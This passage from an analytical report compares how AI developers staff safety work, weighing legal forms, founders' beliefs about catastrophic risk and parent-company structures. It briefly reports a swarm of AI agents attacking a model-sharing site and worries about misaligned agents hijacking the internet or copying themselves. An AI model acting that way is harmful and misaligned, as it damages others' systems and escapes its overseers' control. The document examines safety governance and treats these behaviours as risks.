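The small AI safety team that the Post describes worked mainly to prevent severe harms such as cyberattacks, so its size doesn't directly measure how many people worked on image safeguards. Thirty biological and cyber specialists might have done nothing to stop the undressing. The small team and the loose rules on images may also both have resulted from xAI's priority of catching up with OpenAI quickly. In that case, hiring more safety staff without changing that priority would have prevented only part of the harm.

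## Do founding mission and legal form predict safety investment?

Founding mission and legal form predict a developer's safety investment only weakly. Anthropic and OpenAI both have legal duties to the public and publish a lot of safety research. But Google DeepMind has no such duty and publishes more safety research than OpenAI, and xAI, founded as a benefit corporation in 2023, had about four safety staff two years later.

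There are good reasons to expect a stronger link. A public mission in a company's charter lets directors spend money on safety that shareholders might prefer to keep. It may also attract staff who want to do that work, and it can limit how hard investors push for profit. Courts can enforce directors' duties and voting rights up to a point, but not the effect on recruitment.

### Who can enforce a public mission

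Berkeley Law professor Gadinis (2026) describes a July 2026 ruling by Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears many of America's most important company cases. The court held that directors of an ordinary company must act "with the sole focus of stockholder wealth maximization", whereas directors of a public benefit corporation must balance competing interests.

In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Gadinis illustrated the difference with Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered far more than advisers thought Twitter was worth, so its directors had to accept, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a benefit corporation could have weighed other concerns.

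A legal form that lets directors weigh safety against profit matters mainly when safety would clearly cost shareholders money, as when a company holds back a profitable model. It matters less for ordinary budgets, because directors of any company can pay for a large safety team if they think it will prevent lawsuits or keep customers, and courts rarely second-guess such decisions.

Only shareholders can sue over how a Delaware benefit corporation balances profit against its other obligations. At a listed company such as Anthropic, they need to own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A pension fund could easily own that much, but it would probably lose the case. Delaware law protects directors who were well informed and had no conflict of interest, unless no sensible person would have approved their decision. A shareholder could also sue because the company was spending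 too much on safety.

Anthropic must report to shareholders on its public benefit only every two years and can keep the report private, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic’s massive IPO is a stress test for public benefit corporations*. Michael Dorff, a law professor quoted there, compares public benefit corporation status to having a friend waiting at the gym, which makes you more likely to go but doesn't force you to.

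Charters are also too vague to settle a dispute about staffing. Willison (2026) quotes versions of Anthropic's charter that Zach Stein-Perlman obtained from Delaware. In 2021 the company's purpose was to develop AI responsibly for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement". Later versions replaced this with humanity's long-term benefit. Neither version specifies how many staff or how much compute a responsible developer needs.

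The table compares five Western developers. The last column repeats the Future of Life Institute's count of safety papers, which is an imperfect measure of investment but covers all five.

| Developer | Legal form | Who can enforce a public mission | Safety papers, 2023 to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation with an independent trust | The trust, by replacing directors; shareholders, in court | 46 |
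| Google DeepMind | Division of an ordinary company | Nobody | 40 |
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under a non-profit's control | The non-profit, by replacing directors; state attorneys general; shareholders, in court | 28 |
| Meta | Ordinary company | Nobody | 9 |
| xAI | Benefit corporation until May 2024, now part of SpaceX | Nobody | 0 |

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic added a trust because it thought benefit-corporation status wasn't enough. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the status allows directors to consider the public but doesn't make them answer to it. The trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect directors, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). They have no financial stake in the company, and existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic.

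According to La Nación, the trust elects only three of Anthropic's seven directors outright, and other shareholders elect three more, with the founders holding 50.1% of the votes. The trust nominates the seventh, but a board committee that the founders are expected to control must agree. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, sits on that committee, according to Reuters' *Who controls powerful AI?* Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor quoted in DT Next's *Corporate experiment*, said the changes before the stock-market listing "watered down" the trust's authority without fundamentally changing how the company is run.

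All seven founders, together with a majority of voting shareholders, can also dissolve the trust, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita told NPR that in a dispute over delaying a model for more tests, the founders and employees could together remove the trustees' power.

The arrangement therefore protects Anthropic's mission better from outside investors than from its founders. Anthropic expected the trustees to focus on extreme risks, such as whether managers had enough incentive to test future models for catastrophic dangers, and to leave everyday decisions alone. The arrangement wasn't designed to set budgets. Trustees who thought the safety team was too small could advise the company to enlarge it or try to replace directors, but they couldn't hire anyone themselves.

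These limits on investors' power haven't made it noticeably harder for Anthropic to raise money. Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader there, told DT Next that Anthropic would choose safety over profit and that this might put off some investors. But few of the investment managers who called him before the listing asked about governance, and Anthropic then raised a record sum.

### OpenAI and the attorneys general

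OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. When it later planned to remove the business from the non-profit's control, former employees and other charities asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene, as Fortune (2025) reported. These officials can take legal action when a charity's leaders misuse its assets or abandon its purpose.

OpenAI abandoned the plan in May 2025. Altman told employees the board had decided to keep the non-profit in control after discussions with the offices of both attorneys general, according to Value the Markets' *OpenAI reverses course*. That October the for-profit business became a public benefit corporation, and the non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.

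The two states' conditions require the company's directors to consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. They also let the Foundation's safety committee stop the release of a model. On paper, the directors' duty is stricter than that of Anthropic's directors, who must balance mission and profit even on safety. OpenAI is also the only developer in the table whose mission public officials can enforce, but those officials have no obvious way to require a particular number of safety researchers.

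### Missions without a binding form

Nevada law required xAI, as a benefit corporation, to have an outsider assess its social impact every year and to publish a report, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. xAI gave up that status in May 2024, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which cites a CNBC story based on state records. A summary of the CNBC story on Dailymotion adds that xAI never published the expected reports and that Musk's lawyer still described it as a benefit corporation in May 2025. If the lawyer didn't notice the change, the status probably had little influence on how people ran the company.

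Nobody has published xAI's safety headcount from before May 2024, so it's impossible to tell whether safety staffing fell after the change. Devin Kim, an engineer who is suing the company, says he first complained about inadequate safety resources seven months after the change.

DeepMind's founders were concerned about the dangers of advanced AI before they sold the company to Google in 2014, and Google agreed to set up an ethics board as part of the deal. The founders then spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, but Google ended those talks in 2021. Google DeepMind still produced one of the largest bodies of published safety research, so a developer doesn't need a binding mission to do so.

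La Nación noted that Google put the motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, though the words had no legal force. Meta has no binding safety mission, and its founders are not known for having one. Its small number of safety papers fits the hypothesis that mission and legal form predict safety investment, but it fits an explanation based on founders' interests equally well.

### OpenAI's dissolved teams

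Comparisons between companies can't isolate the effect of legal form because the companies also differ in other ways. Changes within one company are a better test because many other factors stay the same.

| Date | What happened at OpenAI | Legal form at the time |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | The company formed the Superalignment team | Non-profit in control of a for-profit subsidiary |
| November 2023 | The board fired Altman, who returned within a week | The same |
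| May 2024 | Superalignment's leaders left and the company dissolved the team | The same |
| October 2024 | The company disbanded its AGI Readiness team | The same |
| October 2025 | The business became a public benefit corporation | Non-profit in control of a benefit corporation |
| February 2026 | The company disbanded its Mission Alignment team | The same |

Most of the known losses came before the legal change. The non-profit still controlled the company when Jan Leike resigned as co-leader of Superalignment, the team with the 20% compute pledge, and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

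Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Goldman (2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*) that about 30 people at the company had been working on the safety of future, highly capable AI, and that only about 16 were left by August 2024. John Schulman, a co-founder, was among those who had left. These numbers are one insider's estimate, and Kokotajlo was a critic of the company who had quit in April. He also said that some former Superalignment staff were doing similar work on other teams, so dissolving the team didn't end all its research. Still, a fall of nearly half is large, especially as OpenAI was hiring quickly in other areas. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record.

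The AGI Readiness team advised on how prepared the company and the world were for highly capable AI. Mission Alignment, which OpenAI created in September 2024, had six or seven people who explained and promoted the company's mission. OpenAI described closing Mission Alignment as part of a routine reorganisation, moved the staff to other teams and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, its chief futurist. The closure looks awkward for a company with a legally binding mission, but it was a small loss of safety staff because the team wasn't a technical research group.

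Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in spring 2026. He claimed that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had abandoned a charitable mission in order to enrich insiders (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). His lawyers called Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AGI Readiness and left at the end of 2024 after OpenAI disbanded two safety teams, according to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*. According to NeuronFeed's *Musk lawsuit puts OpenAI safety practices under legal scrutiny*, she testified that the company had been "very research-focused" when she joined but became more focused on products.

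Musk's lawyers chose Campbell because her account helped his case, but it matches what Leike and Kokotajlo had said two years earlier. She left OpenAI before it took its present legal form, so her account doesn't cover the period since then.

According to Courthouse News, the former director Tasha McCauley testified that board members weren't confident they had enough information to make decisions. She was explaining why the non-profit had struggled to use its power. The board did use its strongest legal power in November 2023, when it fired Altman for a lack of candour. Although the mission was supposed to attract committed staff, almost all of them then threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within days.

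OpenAI's lawyers disputed Musk's account of the mission and his motives. Sarah Eddy told the jury that nobody had shown any commitment to keep the business a non-profit, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. Her colleague William Savitt suggested that Musk cared at least as much about profit as OpenAI's team did, Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reported. The judge had told lawyers that "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, so the case couldn't settle whether OpenAI spent enough on safety.

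A stronger objection to the hypothesis comes from Altman's testimony that only a for-profit structure could have raised the money OpenAI needed, as reported in Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). If so, a purer non-profit might have devoted a larger share of its resources to safety but had far fewer chips and researchers in total.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, originally committed the company to pause if a model became too dangerous for its safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped that pledge. Under the new version, the company may delay a dangerous model if it has a significant lead over competitors, but it isn't committed to stopping if they are close behind. Anthropic also promised to publish goals for its safety work and regular reports on the risks of its models.

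The company argued that if careful developers stopped alone, those with weaker protections would set the pace, and the company would lose the chance to study the most advanced models. It also said that its tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that a single company couldn't meet some of the strictest security standards.

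Anthropic was a public benefit corporation with a trust both before and after it weakened its pause pledge, so its legal form was not enough to preserve the pledge. Competition is a better explanation for the change. Axios reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which have different legal forms, also weakened their pause pledges.

The rewrite is weaker evidence about spending. A company can drop a promise to pause while hiring more safety researchers, and Anthropic hasn't published figures that would show whether its budget changed. According to Gadinis, the founders wrote in the letter that opens Anthropic's prospectus that they had held back their most capable model until its safeguards were ready, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors". This is the company's own account, written for investors, but it suggests that Anthropic still sometimes gives up revenue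 for safety without a binding promise to do so.

### The OpenAI Foundation's money

The clearest financial result of OpenAI's legal form is the OpenAI Foundation's spending, which is separate from the company's own. The Foundation hasn't said how it will divide its initial $25 billion commitment between curing diseases and AI resilience. According to Taylor (2026), in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, it expects to invest at least $1 billion within a year of March 2026 across those two areas, the economic effects of AI and community programmes.

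The AI resilience programme starts with three concerns: children's use of AI, protection from biological threats, and model safety. If the Foundation split the $1 billion equally among the four programmes, and that programme's share equally among the three concerns, model safety would receive about $83 million. The actual split could be very different, but $83 million would exceed the estimated yearly wages of all 119 Anthropic safety staff in the Bloomberg count.

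The case for counting this money is that OpenAI's legal form made it possible. Companies aren't normally controlled by a charity with billions of dollars to give away. The Foundation has a large stake in OpenAI, and the stake will grow as the company's valuation rises, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI Foundation to fund global health and AI safety projects*. But the stake also gives the Foundation a financial reason to want OpenAI to grow quickly, which could conflict with its duty to slow the company down if a model is unsafe.

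Outside grants can't replace safety staff inside the company. A university team can invent a better test for deception, but it can't delay OpenAI's next model or inspect its training without permission. Much of the resilience work will also protect society in general. Bret Taylor, the Foundation's chair, compared it with the cybersecurity that protects power grids, hospitals and banks, according to Digital Health Insights.

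The grants should therefore count as a benefit of OpenAI's legal form, but not in its safety share. Including grants would also make a company that cut its own safety team look more committed to safety if its foundation funded researchers elsewhere. Grants for independent tests of OpenAI's own models are a borderline case, because the tests could replace work the company would otherwise have to pay for.

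### Founders who already cared about safety

Founders choose both a company's legal form and its safety spending, which is the strongest reason to doubt that the form causes the spending. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI wanting to put more emphasis on safety. They made the new company a benefit corporation in 2021 and wrote an early version of the trust into its first major funding agreement, according to Anthropic. They also chose its research priorities. Anthropic would probably have built a large safety team even as an ordinary company.

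The other cases support this objection. DeepMind's founders failed to get the legal independence they wanted, yet its safety research continued. xAI took on a public mission and then dropped it, apparently without much effect on what its staff did. At OpenAI, the non-profit's control didn't stop safety researchers from leaving. Leike and Schulman both moved to Anthropic while OpenAI's board still had no obligation to maximise profit. They had evidently lost confidence in how OpenAI was run.

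Legal form could matter more if leaders change or money becomes tight. Allbirds, a shoe company with an environmental mission, gave up its benefit-corporation status in 2026 after a long fall in its share price and moved into AI computing, Head Topics reported. Anthropic's founders currently have enough votes to resist such pressure. Once most of them have left, their special shares will disappear and the trust will have more influence over the company. Mowshowitz doubts that this would protect safety, because he thinks the trust is good at governance but is not an AI safety body. Trustees like Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, may be well placed to resist an investor who wants the company to abandon its mission, but less able to tell whether Anthropic's interpretability team is too small.

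## Do leaders' beliefs about catastrophic risk decide the size of safety teams?

If founders choose both a company's legal form and its safety spending, their beliefs about danger might predict the spending better than the legal form does. They appear to at some companies, but not at xAI. Dario Amodei has written at length about catastrophic risk, and his company, Anthropic, publishes more safety research than any other developer. Mistral, led by Arthur Mensch, who dismisses such risk, publishes none. Elon Musk has warned for more than a decade that AI could destroy humanity, yet xAI has the smallest safety team that any frontier developer has disclosed.

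### What the leaders have said

In May 2023 Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. The statement placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Amodei has said the most since then. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he doubted that society was mature enough for the power AI would give it, but rejected "doomerism", including the belief that disaster is inevitable. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

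Altman wrote in February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far superintelligence could outstrip people, according to *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026). Hassabis told The Guardian in October 2023 that the world should take AI's risks as seriously as climate change. The Future of Life Institute noted that he has also said he would support a pause in frontier development.

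Musk said in a talk at MIT in October 2014 that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. He signed an open letter calling for a pause in 2023, and a year later put the chance that AI would end humanity at 10% or 20%.

Mark Zuckerberg has rarely discussed extinction. In 2017 he called doomsday warnings about AI irresponsible. By July 2025 he accepted that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly. Mensch told The New York Times in April 2024 that he didn't believe in artificial general intelligence, and compared talk of it to religion. The Future of Life Institute says Mistral's leaders consistently downplay frontier risk and sometimes dismiss it.

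Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, rarely speaks in public. In his two best-known interviews, which he gave to the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2023 and 2024, he talked about reaching general intelligence and about open source, but said little about danger. Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed a statement by Chinese and Western scientists in Beijing in March 2024. It set out "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying itself without permission. Z.ai's leaders have said little on the subject since, and the Future of Life Institute criticised the company for leaving the problem to government guidance.

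The table lists these statements alongside the staffing evidence. The middle column is a rough judgement of what each leader has said in public, which may differ from what he believes.

| Leader | Stated concern about catastrophe | Known safety staff |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, Anthropic | High | 119 in an outside count, March 2026 |
| Altman, OpenAI | High | An unknown part of 254, shared with Google DeepMind and xAI |
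| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | High | An unknown part of the same 254 |
| Musk, xAI | High | Four full-time equivalents, July 2025 |
| Zuckerberg, Meta | Low in 2017, moderate by 2025 | Teams named, no number |
| Mensch, Mistral | Low | Unknown |
| Liang, DeepSeek | Little said | Unknown |
| Zhang, Z.ai | Some in 2024, little since | "10+" |

The match between a leader's beliefs and the evidence on safety is closest for Amodei at Anthropic. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticizes the company's safety culture as inadequate but still calls it relatively strong. The match at Mistral is less certain because it is inferred from the absence of papers and a safety framework, not from a headcount. Mistral is also much smaller than the leading American labs, so it might have few safety staff even if Mensch feared catastrophic risk.

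Musk is the clear exception to the idea that leaders' beliefs about risk decide the size of safety teams, but Altman doesn't fit it well either. He signed the extinction statement only a year before OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team. Nothing suggests that he changed his mind about the danger in between, so something else must have determined how the company used its staff and chips.

### The September 2026 exchange

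On 12 September 2026 Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on common standards, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states.

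Anthropic's only unilateral commitment concerned the evaluators. They would get desks, badges, laptops and permissions much like those of its internal risk staff, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. Providing these would cost little compared with a training run. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* summarizes the essay as saying that a slower pace would also let companies put more into alignment, interpretability and testing, but gives no amounts.

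Altman agreed the same day and promised OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reported that he also saw no need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law. OpenAI had already paused training of its latest model for a little over two weeks. Hassabis said the essay "points towards the right path forward" and mentioned his own proposal for an industry standards body, but announced no new resources.

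Musk replied, "Dario is right". He later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He didn't promise any evaluators or staff. He had a business reason to be friendly, since Anthropic is a major customer for his data centres. Three days after the essay, Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown and pointed to Meta's own delay of a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

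None of these replies included a number of people or a sum of money. Altman's reply matched Anthropic's promise of access, and evaluators with employee-like access could count the safety staff, whose numbers the companies won't disclose.

### Orders from the top

A leader can turn a belief into a larger team by reassigning people. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next frontier model from November to January. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. More than 100 others, including some senior team leaders, were following, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

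If the outside count of 119 in March was right, 100 more people would nearly double it. However, some of the 100 will work on security, which a narrow definition of safety excludes, and Anthropic hasn't said how many will stay after January. The company also continued smaller research projects during the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

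Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model before using it to research future ones, Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported. The rule exempts safety and security work, according to UA.News, so safety researchers could use a new model in their work two weeks before capabilities researchers could.

The larger team may still struggle to keep up with Anthropic's models. METR reviewed the company's internal data and estimated that the models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

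Altman and Brockman wrote the same day that OpenAI had taken a similar step with its next flagship model, but Deutscher does not mention OpenAI transferring any staff. Anthropic's transfer is therefore the best evidence that a leader's concern can directly change staffing, though this evidence comes from the company's own account.

### Managers who share the belief

The head of a company with thousands of employees seldom chooses individual safety researchers, so the beliefs of the managers below them matter too. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by employees of frontier developers, asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development when necessary. Several senior scientists signed it, including Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

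Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist at Meta's AI division, also signed and warned of "unprecedented social and safety risks". He sounds more worried than Zuckerberg. If Meta's safety research grows over the next few years, Zhao may have had more to do with it than Zuckerberg.

At xAI, the manager, Jimmy Ba, may have been less worried about catastrophic risk than the founder, Elon Musk, if Devin Kim's account of Ba is accurate. But Musk could have replaced Ba.

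### Engineers moving to Anthropic

A leader's public warnings can also change a workforce by attracting people who agree, even if the leader never orders a change. Carlsmith (2025) gives a first-hand example in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He had spent years studying the risks of advanced AI at a grant-making foundation before leaving to help design Claude's character.

The broadest figures come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks job changes through public professional profiles. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* that engineers at OpenAI were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI. For DeepMind, the ratio was almost eleven to one. Anthropic had also kept 80% of the employees it hired over the previous two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and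 64% at Meta.

The ratios don't show how many people moved, and company size could account for part of the imbalance. Suppose OpenAI has 3,000 engineers, Anthropic has 1,000, and 1% of each group moves to the other company. Then 30 people go to Anthropic and 10 go to OpenAI, a ratio of three to one, even though both groups are equally likely to move. SignalFire may have adjusted for this, but Nolan's article doesn't explain the calculation. Profiles also rarely give a reason for leaving.

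Safety is only one possible reason why engineers moved to Anthropic. Nolan mentions Anthropic's flexible working, its researchers' autonomy and Claude's popularity with programmers. The figures cover engineers in general, so most of those who moved may have gone to build products. DeepMind's retention rate was almost as high as Anthropic's, which makes it unlikely that engineers were leaving other developers in large numbers because those developers were careless about safety. Jan Leike did cite safety when he left OpenAI for Anthropic, but he was a safety researcher, so his reasons may not be typical.

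Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies usually then take more interest in the practice. If so, recruits' choices could raise standards at rivals as well as at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may name such a practice mainly to seem a good cultural fit.

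The signatures on the July statement are better evidence that worried staff cluster at Anthropic. By 28 July, 533 of the 1,134 signatories worked there, compared with 330 at OpenAI, 62 at Meta and 191 at Google, where DeepMind alone employs about 4,000 people. But employees may sign more readily when their chief executive has signed, as Amodei had. Concern can also lead people to leave Anthropic. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had come from OpenAI, resigned in September because he thought AI companies were putting competition before safety.

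### Reasons to doubt the warnings

Some critics think the warnings are marketing or lobbying. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that AI labs stress security because they plan to sell security products. The Indian Express reported that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, compared Amodei's plan to a cartel. Both have interests of their own, since Huang sells chips to the labs and Gomez competes with them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and about to sell shares.

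The blogger saanyaojha replied in *Dario's Treebeard Problem* that Amodei made the same arguments when OpenAI was clearly ahead. That doesn't settle whether he is sincere, because a company in second place would also gain if the leader slowed down. Amodei's work on AI risks in 2016 is stronger evidence of sincerity, because he had no company of his own to promote then.

A company that gave an insincere warning could still enlarge its safety team to make the warning believable. Safety work also does not necessarily reduce investors' support. WPXI reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay and the staff transfer, though other news may have moved the price.

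Leaders may also come to believe whatever justifies their plans. Mowshowitz argues that Amodei has to believe careful operation can make AI's risks small, because otherwise he couldn't defend building frontier models. In September Amodei wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. That may be an honest change of mind, but it came when Anthropic had a lead to protect. Musk registered xAI in the same month he signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. If strategy shapes belief, a company's safety plans may partly explain what its leader says about risk.

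The Future of Life Institute concluded in July that reassuring messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI didn't match the companies' commercial conduct or their positions on legislation. It called stated commitments an unreliable guide to safety practice. This finding is about conduct in general, not staffing, but it is a good reason to treat the leaders' words with caution. None of the three companies is known to have responded to it directly. When Reuters asked about the previous edition of the institute's report in December 2025, xAI sent an apparently automated message, "Legacy media lies", and Google DeepMind said it would keep improving safety as its models advanced.

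Musk may sincerely fear extinction and still see little use for a safety department. When he launched xAI in July 2023, he argued that the safest AI would be one that tried to understand the universe, because it would find humanity too interesting to destroy. On that view, safety depends on the aims a model gets in training, so the engineers who train it are the safety team. But a company that relied on this idea would need people to test whether its models sought the truth. xAI's risk framework sets a lenient limit on lying, which suggests that such testing was not a priority.

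## Do big technology companies resource safety differently from standalone labs?

Big technology companies organise safety work differently from standalone labs, but having a big parent company doesn't reliably predict how much safety work an AI division does. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division both have rich parent companies that earn most of their money from advertising, yet DeepMind has published more than four times as many safety papers as Meta since 2023.

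### What a parent company changes

A standalone lab has to hire its own lawyers, security engineers and abuse investigators, while an AI division of a big technology company can rely on its parent company's staff. The parent's staff may spend much of their time protecting AI models, but a count of the division's safety staff leaves them out because they work in other departments.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* describes a pre-launch review that included the company's legal, policy, risk and compliance teams as well as its AI division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Two teams in that division wrote the report, one responsible for preparedness, red-teaming and alignment, and the other for AI security. Meta also centrally monitors its model weights for theft and tampering, and has dedicated intelligence staff who study likely attackers.

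A parent company can also pay for research out of its other profits, without persuading outside investors that the work will earn anything. But it also sets the lab's priorities, which may reflect the needs of its other businesses. In late 2022, for example, Google's managers saw ChatGPT as a threat to the company's search engine and hurried to release their own chatbot.

Military work is a less clear example of a parent company's influence. In 2014, DeepMind's founders reportedly got Google to promise not to use their technology for weapons, and in February 2025 Google dropped its general pledge against AI weapons. But the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic and OpenAI, which have no parent company, had also reversed earlier bans on military use.

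### How Google divides the work

DeepMind's AGI Safety & Alignment team studies interpretability and scalable oversight, and tests models for dangerous capabilities. A separate team trains the current Gemini models to behave safely. Members of the first team wrote in August 2024 that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. It had nearly doubled in about twenty months, though they didn't give its starting size.

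Two councils oversee this work. The Responsibility and Safety Council reviews projects against Google's AI principles. The AGI Safety Council, led by DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, studies the risks of more capable future systems and recommends precautions.

Many of the people who deal with abuse work elsewhere in Google. The company's central trust and safety staff write and enforce rules for its products, including Gemini, and a threat intelligence group tracks hackers who try to use the model. At OpenAI, the company's own employees do similar investigations for ChatGPT. An automated search for safety staff could therefore find these investigators at OpenAI but miss their counterparts at Google.

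Google has also moved teams between these groups. In April 2024 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, transferred responsible-AI teams from Google Research to DeepMind, to bring them closer to the people building the models, and moved other responsibility teams into central trust and safety. The first transfer would have raised DeepMind's safety headcount without Google hiring anyone.

### Who can stop a Gemini release

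The Future of Life Institute says it is unclear which body inside Google DeepMind, if any, could stop a release against the wishes of its executives. The institute's reviewers also found no internal or external audit of the company's safety framework, and the institute wants DeepMind to appoint an executive risk officer. DeepMind told the institute that it had fully implemented every policy and process in the framework, which could be true even if the framework gives nobody a veto.

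In April 2023, The New York Times reported that two Google employees who reviewed AI products had tried to stop the launch of Bard, Gemini's predecessor, because they thought it made dangerous statements. Their director, Jen Gennai, changed their assessment before it went to senior managers, and Google released Bard. Gennai said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions in the assessment and listed additional risks. Google called the launch a limited experiment.

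Google has since merged its two main AI labs and written a safety framework, so the Bard case is weak evidence about its current procedure. It does show that a company can employ reviewers without giving them power over a launch.

### Meta's shrinking review teams

Meta's safety staffing is harder to summarise because the company cut some kinds of safety work while building up others.

| Date | Change at Meta | People affected |
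|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | News of a plan to automate most product risk reviews | Unknown |
| June 2025 | Creation of Meta Superintelligence Labs | Unknown number of safety staff |
| October 2025 | Job cuts in the risk organisation and the AI division | More than 100, and about 600 |
| April 2026 | Report on Muse Spark by two safety teams | Unknown |
| May 2026 | Company-wide layoffs, including integrity teams | About 8,000 |
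| June 2026 | Hiring of the team behind Virtue AI, a security start-up | Unknown |
| October 2026 | Departure of the Virtue AI team | Unknown |

For years, Meta's staff reviewed new features for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp before launch, looking for threats to privacy, harm to minors and other problems. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reported from internal documents that the company would soon automate up to 90% of these reviews. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision listing the risks and the requirements for addressing them. The team would then confirm for itself that it had met those requirements. People would review a project if it involved new risks or if the product team asked them to.

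Zvika Krieger, Meta's former director of responsible innovation, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and that Meta doesn't reward them for prioritizing privacy. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing the results.

Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, told IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, that the article had mischaracterised the plan. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said. He said that people write the rules in advance, software applies them, and a person handles any problem the rules don't cover. But he confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decisions. He also listed AI governance, youth protection, and safety and security among the first areas for the new process, whereas in the documents that Allyn and Bond saw, Meta was only considering automating AI safety reviews.

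Automating 90% of Meta's reviews of app features weakened a form of protection that standalone labs with few products never had on the same scale. The 90% figure refers to those reviews, not to a cut in Meta's AI safety staff.

In October 2025, Meta then let go of more than 100 people in its risk team, and its chief privacy officer, Michel Protti, told staff that automated reviews had become more accurate and reliable, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025). Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* reported that the cuts were in Meta's privacy and risk management teams, so many of these employees probably worked on legal compliance rather than frontier models. Meta also cut 600 jobs in Superintelligence Labs that week, according to Shibu's *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (2025). It is unknown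 how many of those people worked on safety.

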